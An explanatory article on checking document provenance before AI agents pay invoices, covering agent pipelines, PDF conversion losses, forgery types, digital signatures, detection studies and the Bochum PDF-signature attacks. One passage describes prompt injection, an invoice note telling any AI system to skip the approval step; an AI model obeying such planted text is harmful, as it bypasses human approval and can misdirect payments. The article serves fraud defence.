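# Checking where a document came from before an AI agent acts on it

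## What does an AI agent see when it reads a document, and what can be false about it?

Document verification means checking who issued a document, and whether anyone has changed it since, before acting on it. Clerks in banks, insurers and accounts departments have long done this by eye and by telephone, and AI agents now do some of the reading. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a mailbox, an accounting program or a payment system, so its output can trigger actions. Agents that handle invoices, insurance claims or loan files work mostly from PDFs, scans and photographs from outsiders, and some of those files are forged.

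Every check involves an issuer and a relying party. The issuer is the person or organisation named as the document's source. The relying party is the organisation (or its agent) that must decide whether to act on the document. At first, the relying party has only a page that looks right, and almost anyone can copy a page's appearance, so it needs better evidence about the issuer.

Companies have adopted AI in this work much faster than they have given it authority over money. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 67% of finance teams already use AI in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, but only 39% have built the operating model to run it at scale. That use can range from text recognition to payment, so the 67% figure doesn't show how many teams have agents that pay. In the related job of cash flow management, *Finance Embraces Gen AI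 but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that 80% of finance teams use generative AI, up from 16% a year earlier, but only 5% use AI agents, about the same as the year before.

Figures on document fraud are weaker. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the identity-verification company Entrust, which classed 57.46% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024 as digital forgery. This figure covers only the fraud one company caught among its own customers, so it doesn't measure how many forgeries got through or what they cost. Wu and colleagues also warn that public reporting cannot measure how often people misuse current image generators.

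### One invoice, from mailbox to payment

Suppose a joinery firm emails a furniture retailer a PDF invoice for €18,400. The invoice lists the firm's bank account number, which ends in 4417. Someone intercepts the email and changes only that number, to one ending in 9052, so the letterhead, tax number, order number and total are still correct.

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes how an agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software, processes invoices. The agent watches a mailbox and makes a separate entry for each PDF that arrives. A human supervisor looks over the email and the attachment. A Microsoft service then uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, and extracts the invoice details. Next, the agent looks for the supplier in the company's records. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it searches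 first by government registration numbers such as the VAT number, then by similar names and addresses, and then with an AI search through the supplier list and past transactions. The agent suggests a ledger account for each line and prepares a draft, which a person must approve before it enters the books.

The joinery's altered invoice would match the supplier exactly, because it carries the joinery's own VAT number. As Microsoft describes it, the match doesn't depend on the bank account.

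An unknown supplier gets more checks. When the agent creates a new supplier record, the record stays blocked until a person releases it, and Microsoft notes that companies usually approve suppliers and their bank accounts by calling the supplier's finance department. The agent takes no part in that approval. A known supplier with a new account number may never trigger the call. The outcome then depends on where the payment step gets the account number. If it uses the number in the retailer's own records, the money goes to 4417 and the fraud fails. If it uses the number on the invoice, or if somebody updates the records to match the invoice, the money goes to 9052.

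Microsoft's agent stops at a draft, though the company intends to make some steps optional eventually. In other designs, agents also make the payment. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists accounts-payable agents that capture invoices from PDFs or images, look for duplicates, validate the data, propose payments and execute them. They validate an invoice by comparing it with purchase orders, contracts and business rules. The joinery's invoice matches the order in goods and price, so it would pass unless a business rule compares account numbers.

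Having a person approve the agent's action does not necessarily help. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent at Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank, moves customers' money based on a photographed bill or invoice. The agent extracts the recipient's name, the bank, the account number or another identifier, the amount and the payment reference, and tests them against rules such as a non-zero amount and a valid bank name. The bank's systems next check the balance, the transaction limits and the money-laundering rules. The customer then sees a summary and approves, declines or edits it. Transfers above 250 ringgit also require a second proof of identity.

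The account ending in 9052 can satisfy all of those rules because it is a real bank account. The customer's approval shows that they want to make the payment described in the summary, but it is poor evidence that the account belongs to the joinery, because the agent wrote the summary from the altered page.

### What conversion discards

A model usually receives a converted version of a PDF. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that software turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives both to the Claude models. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for models that can process images, and Google also gives its Gemini models page images and embedded text. Other file types lose more in conversion. OpenAI's interface passes on the text of a Word document but leaves out embedded pictures and charts.

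The images may also be coarser than the originals. Google scales large pages down to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels, and OpenAI lets developers choose a low or high level of detail for PDF pages. For scans sent as image files, Anthropic's *Vision* says its newer models accept at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, so it must shrink to roughly 1,620 by 2,300, which leaves about 43% of the original pixels. That is enough to read an account number, but a faint difference in sharpness or noise around an edited digit may not survive. Anthropic also says the model receives no image metadata, and tells customers not to rely on the model to detect fakes.

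The table sets out what each form of conversion does to the evidence in a PDF.

| Part of the original file | In the page image | In the extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Visible words and figures | Kept, sometimes at lower resolution | Kept, if the file contains text and not only a scan |
| Digital signature | Lost, though a drawn seal or name remains | Lost |
| Metadata, such as the creation date and the program used | Lost | Lost |
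| Edit history, such as earlier saved versions | Lost | Lost |
| Hidden layers and invisible text | Lost | May remain, with no sign that it was invisible |

The most serious loss is the signature. A digital signature depends on the exact bytes of the file, and a picture of the page has different bytes, so the signature would not match the picture even if the two were sent together. All that remains of the signature is whatever the signing program drew on the page to show that someone had signed, and anyone can copy that.

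A person looking at the page cannot see hidden text, but extraction can pick it up, so the model may work from words its human supervisor never saw. The extracted text can also differ from the page image in an ordinary field, such as an account number.

Many systems then reduce the document further. One extractor in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) gives a language model the text of an invoice and a schema, which lists the fields wanted. The model returns those fields in JSON, a plain format of names and values, and leaves missing ones empty. By the time an agent calls the payment tool, the joinery's invoice may be only a payee, an account number, a sum and a reference, with nothing to show that 9052 is less trustworthy than 4417.

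None of this destroys the original file. Microsoft's agent keeps the imported PDF where supervisors can open it, and a separate program could examine that file and pass the result to the agent. The difficulty comes with rendered input, where the model receives only a picture of the document's pages, without the underlying file. For example, if the joinery mails a paper invoice and the retailer scans it, the retailer never has a file that the joinery could have signed.

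### Four ways an invoice can mislead

Changing the account number is **tampering**, which means altering part of a genuine document. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, whose guidance Wu and colleagues cite, describes invoice fraud in which altered payment instructions accompany a supplier's compromised correspondence. *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (Dhouib, Buscaldi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five common ways to tamper with text: moving it within an image, bringing it in from another image, adding new text, removing text and filling the gap, and covering it with a patch of background. The paper notes that careful tampering by hand can be hard to detect.

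A stranger might instead write a whole invoice in the joinery's name for work that nobody ordered. This is **fabrication**, and there is no genuine original to compare the invoice with. Wu and colleagues mention two corporate examples that the Chinese press examined in April 2026: a false announcement of an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved. They argue that image generators could also produce realistic invoices. However, the published advisories on invoice fraud do not link documented cases to any named generator.

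The joinery's own invoice can also mislead the retailer without any forger. The joinery might bill for forty doors after delivering thirty, or a dishonest employee might put a private account number into the invoice template, so that the invoice leaves the firm with 9052 already on it. Either invoice would be an **authentic document with false contents**, because nobody has altered it since the joinery issued it. To the retailer, the one with 9052 looks just like the tampered version, and paying it sends the money to the wrong account in the same way.

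A newer problem is an **authentic document with instructions aimed at the agent**. The joinery's invoice might have all the right figures but also a line in the notes telling any AI system to skip the approval step. Prompt injection is when an agent takes text in the material it is reading as an instruction. Microsoft reports testing its agent with malicious invoice content but gives no results in its FAQ.

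| Failure | Comes from the issuer it names? | Unchanged since issue? | Can a provenance check expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Originally, yes | No | Yes, if the issuer protected the file |
| Fabrication | No | It was never issued | Yes, if genuine documents carry proof of origin |
| Authentic, with false contents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authentic, with instructions for the agent | Yes | Yes | No |

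How useful a check is depends heavily on the conditions in the last column. A missing signature counts against an invoice only if the joinery normally signs its invoices. If it signs none of them, the genuine invoice and the forged one are both unsigned, and a signature check cannot tell them apart. A check still has some value for the two authentic documents, because it ties the false bill or the planted instruction to a known firm that the retailer can confront.

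### Why a genuine record can support a false claim

Provenance is the record of who made a document, when and with what, and of any changes since. Integrity means only that the document has not changed since a given moment, such as its signing. An authentic document comes from the issuer it names, and nobody has altered it. None of these shows that what the document says is true.

A file can have integrity and still be fake. If the stranger who fabricated the joinery's invoice signs the file with their own key, the file has perfect integrity from then on.

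A document's provenance can be accurate even when its content is false. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The post carried an accurate label saying that AI had generated the video, but no bridge had collapsed, and the Chinese authorities detained the publisher despite the label. According to the review, signed provenance records have the same limit, because a valid record can document how a file was produced without establishing that the event in it took place. The bill for forty doors shows that an authentic document can also be false, since the joinery really did send it.

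### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The strongest evidence of integrity comes from cryptography, starting with a hash, which is a short value that a program computes from a file. The hash changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing 4417 to 9052 in the joinery's invoice gives it an entirely different hash. A hash alone protects very little, because the person who altered the invoice can compute the new hash and send it in place of the old one.

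A digital signature deals with that by using a pair of keys. The joinery keeps the secret key to itself and gives the public key to everyone. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The joinery's software computes the hash of the invoice.
2. It combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature, and attaches the signature to the invoice.
3. The retailer's software computes the hash again, from the invoice that actually arrived.
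4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

RSA, a widely used signature scheme, can be worked by hand with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the invoice's hash is 4. To sign, the joinery raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the retailer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If the altered invoice has a hash of 5, the signature still yields 4, and the check fails. To sign the altered invoice, the forger would need the secret key. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out that key, so real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and the scheme's security depends on how hard they are to factor.

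So far the retailer knows only that the holder of some secret key signed the file. The forger can also make a pair of keys and claim that they belong to the joinery. A certificate addresses this problem. It is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certification authority, that a given public key belongs to a named holder. The retailer's software keeps a list of authorities it trusts and accepts the joinery's key only if one of them has signed a certificate for it. The retailer now depends on that authority to have checked the identity of whoever requested the certificate. The software must also check that the certificate names the supplier it expects to pay, because a valid signature from an unrelated firm does not show that the joinery sent the bill.

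A certificate lasts for a fixed period, but a thief can copy the joinery's secret key before that period ends and sign invoices that pass every test above. The joinery then asks the authority to revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires, and the authority publishes the revocation. This protects only relying parties whose software checks for revocations.

After a revocation, the retailer needs to separate the thief's invoices from the honest ones the joinery signed before the theft, of which there may be hundreds. The date inside a signature may come from the signer's own computer, where the signer or the thief can set it at will. A trusted timestamp comes from an independent service, which receives a hash, adds the time, and signs the two together. This is evidence that the hashed data existed by then. If the timestamp covers the joinery's signature and predates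 the theft, the retailer can keep relying on that invoice.

### How to read a detector's score

When a document has no signature to check, a relying party may use a forensic detector, a program that looks for traces of tampering or fabrication in the document's pixels or file structure. A detector typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough to delay a payment.

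The false-positive rate is the share of genuine documents that a check wrongly flags. Suppose the retailer receives 1,010 invoices, of which 10 are forged, and its detector catches 9 of the forgeries with a false-positive rate of 2%. The detector also flags 20 of the 1,000 genuine invoices, so 20 of its 29 alarms are false. If there were only one forgery alongside the 1,000 genuine invoices, the detector would still raise 20 false alarms and at most one real one.

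AUC measures how well a detector's scores rank documents before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a random forged document scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, two forged invoices might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one forged and one genuine invoice. The forgery at 0.9 scores higher than all three genuine invoices, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The forged invoice therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.83.

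If the retailer flags everything above 0.5, this detector catches one of the two forgeries and delays one honest supplier. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both forgeries and still delays the same supplier. The AUC is 0.83 at both thresholds, and it would stay at 0.83 if forgeries were a hundred times rarer, even though nearly all the alarms would then be false.

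## Can people or general AI models spot a forged document by looking?

The easiest way for a retailer to check an invoice is to ask a clerk, or the language model that already reads its invoices, whether the page looks genuine. Neither check needs the supplier to have signed anything. Researchers tested both in 2026. People did no better than guessing at spotting forgeries made by the strongest image generators. General models rarely flagged genuine documents, but they missed a large share of the forgeries. The results also depend on whether the forger changed one field or made the whole page.

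### Edits to a genuine document

The altered account number on the joinery's invoice is a small edit to an otherwise real page. In *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested edits of about that size. They used OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2 to make 3,066 forgeries from retail receipts and business forms, changing fields such as totals, dates and transaction numbers. The technique is called inpainting, which ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes as replacing a small part of a picture with new pixels that match the lighting, texture and formatting around them.

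In one test, 120 people saw forged documents together with their originals and cast 365 votes on which was the fake. They were right 50.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few votes, the true rate could be from about 45% to 55%, so people may have a slight ability that the test missed. But their task was easier than a clerk's, because a clerk who receives a forged invoice doesn't have the genuine one to compare it with.

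GPT-Image-2 was hardly better than guessing at judging its own work, with an AUC of 0.532 (guessing scores 0.5). ChannelNews reported that it called nearly 85% of its fakes genuine, and that more detailed prompts made the results worse by introducing false reasoning. Lowering the threshold for calling a document fake would not help much with an AUC this low, even if a high threshold explains the 85%.

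Forensic detectors also struggled, so people's lack of training is probably not the main problem. The detectors TruFor and DocTamper had AUCs of 0.962 and 0.852 on conventional splices, where a forger pastes in a piece of another image. Their AUCs fell to 0.599 and 0.585 on the GPT-Image-2 edits.

A forger can also rewrite the text inside a PDF instead of altering an image, which keeps the issuer's fonts and layout. In October 2026, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues) tested whether experienced reviewers notice such edits. The first author supplied 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. AI coding agents replaced the author's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged PDFs. The amounts, dates and balances stayed the same.

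Three freelancers who had worked as loan processors or underwriters (the people who assess loan applications) each reviewed one applicant's files. The researchers asked them to note any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but did not tell them that the files were forged. They returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "Clear", 15 "Suspicious" and two "Insufficient information". The researchers then checked every stated concern against the original documents and found that only 14 judgements (10.6%) were based on a real trace of the edit.

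All 14 were mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that ended differently in two parts of one statement, or a taxpayer number that differed between two forms. The reviewers were wrong about the visual flaws they reported. For seven savings statements, they wrote that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. Those seven count among the 14 only because the reviewer also noticed a mismatched account number. Three more judgements were "Suspicious" because of details that were also in the originals, such as an empty brokerage account.

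The reviewers also missed most of the mismatches. They caught nine of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but just five of the 78 that contradicted only another file in the package. They found no trace of the edit in the 31 files with no mismatch. Software can compare numbers across files without judging how a page looks, so it might catch more mismatches. The joinery's invoice gives a reviewer even less to compare, since it may print the account number only once. In that case, nothing on the page contradicts 9052, and only the retailer's own records would show the difference.

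The 10.6% figure is rough because it comes from only three people, who each saw a different package. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study can't show how often the same reviewers would have flagged an honest applicant. The researchers knew about the mismatches and left them in. A more careful forger would have removed every clue the reviewers successfully used, although the reviewers might then have found others. Each reviewer earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes a file, but nobody recorded how long they actually took. One reviewer later reported labelling errors and changed 18 of the group's 33 "Suspicious" judgements to "Clear".

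Both studies come from a group tied to Scam AI, a company that sells document-fraud detection and lists the 3,066 forgeries among its datasets as AIForge-Doc v2. The loan paper describes its authors as employees of the company, though a note on its first page lists some as independent researchers. The company benefits if lenders conclude that looking at documents isn't enough, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the results. Work by teams at universities in Canada and China points in a similar direction, at least for images that a model made from scratch.

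### Pages that a model made from scratch

A generator that makes a whole page has to get everything right, including the paper, the lighting and every line of text, which ought to give a viewer more chances to notice a mistake. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, for *Can You Trust What You See?*. Six image generators each made a counterpart to every photograph, for a total of 1,200 synthetic images. The 136 human participants, who had no forensic training, judged 20 images each, half of them real, and four general AI models judged all 1,400.

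People were right 64.8% of the time. They missed 34.6% of the synthetic images and rejected 35.8% of the real ones. None of the four models called a real photograph synthetic, but with 200 real photographs in the test, a false-positive rate of about 1% could easily have gone unseen. On average, the models caught only 44.1% of the synthetic images. Three programs built specifically to detect AI images caught between none and 9.2%.

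Detection depended heavily on which generator made the image. People caught 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. General AI models caught an average of 97.6% of the Qwen images and 5.9% of the Gemini images.

Receipts were the category closest to an invoice. People caught about 71% of the fake ones, their best rate after two kinds of damage photograph, but they also rejected 51.3% of the real ones. In their written reasons, they mentioned creases, blur and crooked alignment, which are ordinary features of a crumpled till receipt. One person objected that "the receipt is warped, not a clean rectangle". The loan reviewers made the same mistake with the shaded bands. People's expectations probably matter too. Tan and colleagues had told their participants that some images might be AI-generated, whereas the loan reviewers had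 no such warning and passed most of what they saw. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, but if it is right, the main effect of warning clerks about forgeries could be to delay more payments to honest suppliers.

The models' caution looks easier to fix. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its stated confidence into a single score and calculated its AUC. People reached 0.69, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.81, and only one of the four models did worse than people. So most of the models detected more than their verdicts showed, and a different threshold could recover some of it.

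The explanations that models give are less useful. When GPT-5.1 labelled an image real, 96% of its reasons were stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible artifacts, with nothing specific to the picture. Its confidence ratings were also misleading. It was right 65% of the time at level 5 on a seven-point scale, but only 29% of the time at level 7. Part of that drop comes from the test's mix of images. Six in seven were synthetic, so a model that confidently labelled nearly everything real would often be wrong. In an accounts department where nearly every invoice is genuine, the same habit would make the model look accurate even though it would miss most forgeries.

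People and models go wrong on different images, so using both helps somewhat. People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%. Adding more models helps much less, because all four models missed the same 38.8% of synthetic images, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent.

Most of those images show objects, and fakes are harder to spot when they contain text. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images full of text, mostly screenshots, with about a fifth showing paper documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 37.8% of the text-filled fakes made with GPT-Image-2, but 93.3% of the everyday scenes the same generator made with no visible text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 50.9% of the text-filled fakes and 87.3% of the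 scenes, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 55.1% and 73.3%.

All three models were 11 to 13 points more accurate on pictures of paper than on screenshots. This suggests they would do worse on emailed invoices, since a PDF turned into a page image is more like a screenshot than a photograph of paper. *Beyond Natural Images* reports a similar gap for detection programs, which are worse at detecting edits in documents that began as files than in documents photographed by a camera.

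The kind of document can matter even more than the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on six kinds of image made by GPT-Image-2 in *TextRich*. The model caught 85% of the generated receipts but only 7% of the generated tables, and it flagged genuine tables more often than generated ones. The receipt result may overstate the model's ability, because the genuine receipts all came from one public collection of scans and the model could have been responding to the look of that collection. Invoices usually contain a table, so neither figure applies to them directly.

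| Who judged | What they judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 people | Evidence photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% | Tan and colleagues |
| The same people | Receipts and lists only | 70.9% | 51.3% | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Evidence photographs | 57.8% | 0% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | Evidence photographs | 32.2% | 0% | Tan and colleagues |
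| Gemini 3 Pro | Screenshots and paper | 55.1% | 6.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screenshots and paper | 50.9% | 1.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots and paper | 37.8% | 2.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Receipts | 84.7% | 3.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Tables | 6.9% | 11.1% | Wang and colleagues |

Suppose the retailer with 1,010 invoices, 10 of them forged, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look at every page. At the rates in the table, the model would catch about five forgeries, miss the other five, and flag 12 genuine invoices. That might be useful as a cheap first filter, provided nobody treats the unflagged invoices as verified. The estimate also assumes that all ten forgeries are whole pages made by a generator. A single altered account number would probably be harder to see.

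The newer figures warrant some caution. Zhang and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 77.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't match the average of its separate rates for real and fake images, about 74%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since those tests, which may catch more fakes, but image generators are improving too.

### Why identity documents gave a different answer

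*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) reports more reassuring results. Vinogradov tested publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Google's Nano Banana, on identity documents. The models could imitate the layout and colours of a card, but not the features that a forensic examiner looks for.

Documents generated from a text description often had unreadable pseudo-text and looked too clean. When a model worked from an existing design, it smoothed out the fine security patterns and distorted small lettering. Portraits that should have looked laser-engraved looked like grey digital photographs. Some models also changed parts of the document they were supposed to leave alone. Vinogradov concluded that the models pose a limited threat where verification includes checking materials and textures.

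This was one expert's inspection of selected examples, with no second examiner. Vinogradov did not count successes or failures, or submit the images to a working verification system. The study shows what a trained person can find when they know the image is artificial, not how often a bank employee would notice.

Part of the disagreement comes from newer image generators. Vinogradov did not test GPT-Image-2, and some of the generators in that study, such as Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1, were already old. Newer generators have largely stopped garbling text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, general AI models had far more trouble spotting forgeries from GPT-Image-2, which rendered text most faithfully, than from Qwen-Image-2, which rendered it least faithfully.

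But the date of the models can't be the whole explanation. Vinogradov's set included Nano Banana Pro, which Google also calls Gemini-3-Pro-Image. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people could not tell that model's pictures from real photographs. A model that makes a convincing picture of a damaged parcel can still fail on a passport, because a passport has holograms, microscopic print and special inks, all designed to be hard to copy. An ordinary invoice has none of these, only common fonts on a white page, so there is much less for a generator to get wrong or an examiner to check.

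The type of document and how closely it was inspected therefore seem to matter more than the age of the models, at least for the security features. None of these studies tested identity documents and invoices with the same generator and the same judges, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. A newer generator might also be able to reproduce some of the patterns that earlier ones could not.

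Even for identity documents, the reassurance depends on a good picture. Vinogradov warns that low resolution, blur, compression and poor lighting can hide the details an examiner needs, and that forged documents have already passed some companies' checks. An AI agent may have the same problem with every document it reads, because the model often receives a reduced image of the page. Vinogradov points to guidance from the financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which encourages financial institutions to check holograms and microprinting. One way is to ask the customer for a short video of the document being tilted, which shows whether the hologram changes.

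## What does a digital signature on a PDF prove, and has it been defeated?

Since looking at a page often isn't enough, the retailer might ask the joinery to sign its invoices digitally. A correct signature check would catch the changed account number however well the forger had matched the font, because it checks the bytes of the file. Some large companies already sign their PDF invoices, including Amazon, Decathlon and the car rental company Sixt, according to *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019).

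The same paper showed that 21 of 22 PDF viewers would accept altered copies of signed files. The researchers, most at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, exploited mistakes in how the viewers decided which bytes to check and which page to show, without breaking the cryptography. Members of the group later found related problems in the PDF specification itself. Software companies have fixed many of these problems, but researchers were still finding new ones in 2025.

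### How software signs and checks a PDF

A PDF file contains text, fonts and pictures, a table with the position of each item, and a short trailer that marks where a PDF viewer should start reading. A program can edit the file without changing any of this existing content by adding new items to the end, with a new table and trailer. The viewer then uses the new items in place of the old ones. This is called an incremental update.

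Signing software also works by adding to the end of the file. With invented sizes, the joinery's invoice would go through these steps:

1. The software adds a signature object to the invoice and reserves space in it for the signature. The file is now 100,000 bytes long, and the reserved space takes up 16,000 of them, starting at position 80,000.
2. It writes down the byte range, which is four numbers showing what the signature covers. For this invoice they are 0, 80,000, 96,000 and 4,000, meaning 80,000 bytes from the start of the file and another 4,000 from position 96,000.
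3. It computes the hash of those 84,000 bytes.
4. It signs the hash with the joinery's secret key and puts the signature and the certificate into the reserved space.

The gap is there because a signature can't be part of the data it signs. The software can also put a trusted timestamp of the signature in the gap.

The retailer's software reads the byte range, computes the hash again and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks whether that key can be trusted. The authority that certified the joinery usually has a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain continues up to a root authority that the software already trusts. The software checks the signature, the dates and the revocation status at each link. With a trusted timestamp, it can check whether the joinery's certificate was valid at the time of signing, even if the certificate has since expired.

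Viewers show the result in different ways, and Adobe's uses green for a valid signature from a trusted signer, yellow for an untrusted key and red for an invalid signature. According to Mladenov and colleagues, the viewers they tested came with their own lists of trusted authorities and ignored the operating system's list by default, so one program may trust a certificate that another doesn't.

Incremental updates make the check much harder. Suppose somebody adds 3,000 bytes to the end of the signed invoice. The file is now 103,000 bytes long, but the byte range still ends at 100,000. The hash of the signed part still matches, but the signature doesn't cover the last 3,000 bytes, which may change what a PDF viewer displays.

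If software rejected every file with something added after the signature, two companies couldn't both sign a contract, because the second signature is itself an addition that the first doesn't cover. Most viewers therefore try to tell harmless additions from harmful ones. According to slides from the PDF Association (2020), an industry group, proving the signer's identity works as it does for other kinds of file, but proving integrity "can be a nightmare" because PDF is so flexible.

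### Approval, certification and pictures of signatures

PDF has two types of digital signature, which Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues compare in *Breaking the Specification* (2021). An approval signature records one state of the document. Other people can sign the document afterwards, but other changes invalidate the original signature or trigger a warning in most viewers.

A certification signature lets the document's owner decide in advance what others may change. It must be the first signature in the file, and there can be only one. The owner chooses one of three levels:

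| Level | What others may do after certification |
|---|---|
| P1 | Nothing |
| P2 | Fill in forms and add signatures |
| P3 | Fill in forms, add signatures and add annotations, such as comments or highlighting |

P2 and P3 are useful for a contract that moves between two companies. An invoice normally needs no comments or countersignature, so the joinery would lose nothing by choosing P1.

A picture of a handwritten signature is neither of these, and even the signs a viewer displays around a page can be fake. In *Visual Signature Spoofing in PDFs*, from the security company SEC Consult, Tobias Friese describes an unsigned PDF that imitated the signature bar and panels of Adobe's reader. The imitation was convincing only in Adobe's program, because Foxit Reader and Okular lacked the scripting functions it needed. It also lagged when the user scrolled, and its windows wouldn't move. SEC Consult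 judged the imitation unlikely to survive close inspection.

A model that receives page images can't drag a window, but the images shouldn't include a signature bar anyway, because the bar is part of the viewer rather than the page. If a page image contains a green tick or a line reading "signature valid", somebody put it in the document.

### PAdES and qualified signatures

PAdES (PDF Advanced Electronic Signatures), the European standard for signing PDFs, adds rules to the general PDF specification. For example, the byte range must cover the whole file except the signature itself. PAdES also has levels for documents that people need to check years later. The basic level holds only the signature and certificate. Higher levels add a trusted timestamp, then the certificates and revocation records needed for a later check, and finally further timestamps that protect all of this as older cryptography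 weakens.

PAdES is a technical format. A signature's legal weight comes from eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Under eIDAS, even a typed name or a scanned signature can count as an electronic signature. An *advanced* signature must also identify the signer, be under the signer's control and reveal later changes. A *qualified* signature is an advanced signature made with a qualified certificate and a certified device that protects the secret key. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

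An organisation uses a seal where a person would use a signature, so the joinery's owner could sign an invoice or the company could seal it. A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the data are intact and come from the organisation named in the certificate. The other side can still try to disprove this, and the presumption doesn't cover whether the joinery delivered forty doors.

*Using CEF Digital Service Infrastructures in the Smart4Health Project* (2020), a paper on exchanging health records, describes how to get a qualified signature. The signer gets a qualified certificate from a provider on the EU's trusted lists, then signs through the provider's service or with other software. The retailer can check the same lists to see whether a provider is qualified. A PAdES signature can be valid without being qualified, so software that checks only the format and the cryptography can't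 determine whether the legal presumption applies.

### What a valid signature settles about the invoice

Suppose the retailer's software checks signatures perfectly. The result still depends on what the forger did.

| What happened to the joinery's invoice | Result of a correct check |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed 4417 to 9052 after signing | Invalid |
| Somebody sent an altered copy with no signature | No signature found |
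| A stranger signed a fabricated invoice with a home-made certificate | Intact, but from an untrusted signer |
| A stranger signed it with a real certificate in their own name | Valid, in the stranger's name |
| A thief signed it through the joinery's account | Valid, in the joinery's name |
| An employee put 9052 on the invoice before signing | Valid, in the joinery's name |

The missing signature on the altered copy is a warning only if the joinery normally signs its invoices. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most certificates people exchange as documents are unsigned, and it looks for clues in the files' structure instead.

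A stranger with a real certificate is more dangerous, because the viewer may show the same green tick for the stranger's signature as for the joinery's. An agent that receives only the word "valid" couldn't tell the two apart, so it also needs the name in the certificate. Names can be ambiguous, but a certificate for a qualified seal includes the company's official registration number where there is one, which is easier for software to match.

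If a thief has taken over the joinery's signing account, the retailer can't detect it by checking the signature. Many firms sign through an online service that keeps the secret key, so the thief may need only the login and whatever second proof of identity the service requires. The joinery can revoke the certificate once it notices the theft, but the retailer may already have paid. A timestamp doesn't help much. If the thief signed on Monday and the joinery revoked the certificate on Wednesday, the timestamp correctly shows that the signing came before the revocation. The retailer would also need to know when the theft happened.

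A valid signature still rules out simple interception, where somebody edits an invoice on its way to the retailer, but it is no evidence that the joinery's owner ever saw the account number.

### The Bochum attacks

The idea of changing what a signed PDF displays predates the Bochum studies. Zumbiehl published an attack based on similar ideas in *Collisions in PDF Signatures* (2010). He called the problem a deficiency in the standard and warned readers not to believe companies that claimed to have fixed it in their own products.

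In 2019 Mladenov and colleagues made the first large comparison of how PDF viewers check signatures. They assumed the attacker had one PDF signed by somebody the victim trusted, but not the signer's secret key. In one demonstration they changed the content of an invoice signed by Amazon, and Adobe Acrobat still reported that nobody had modified it since signing.

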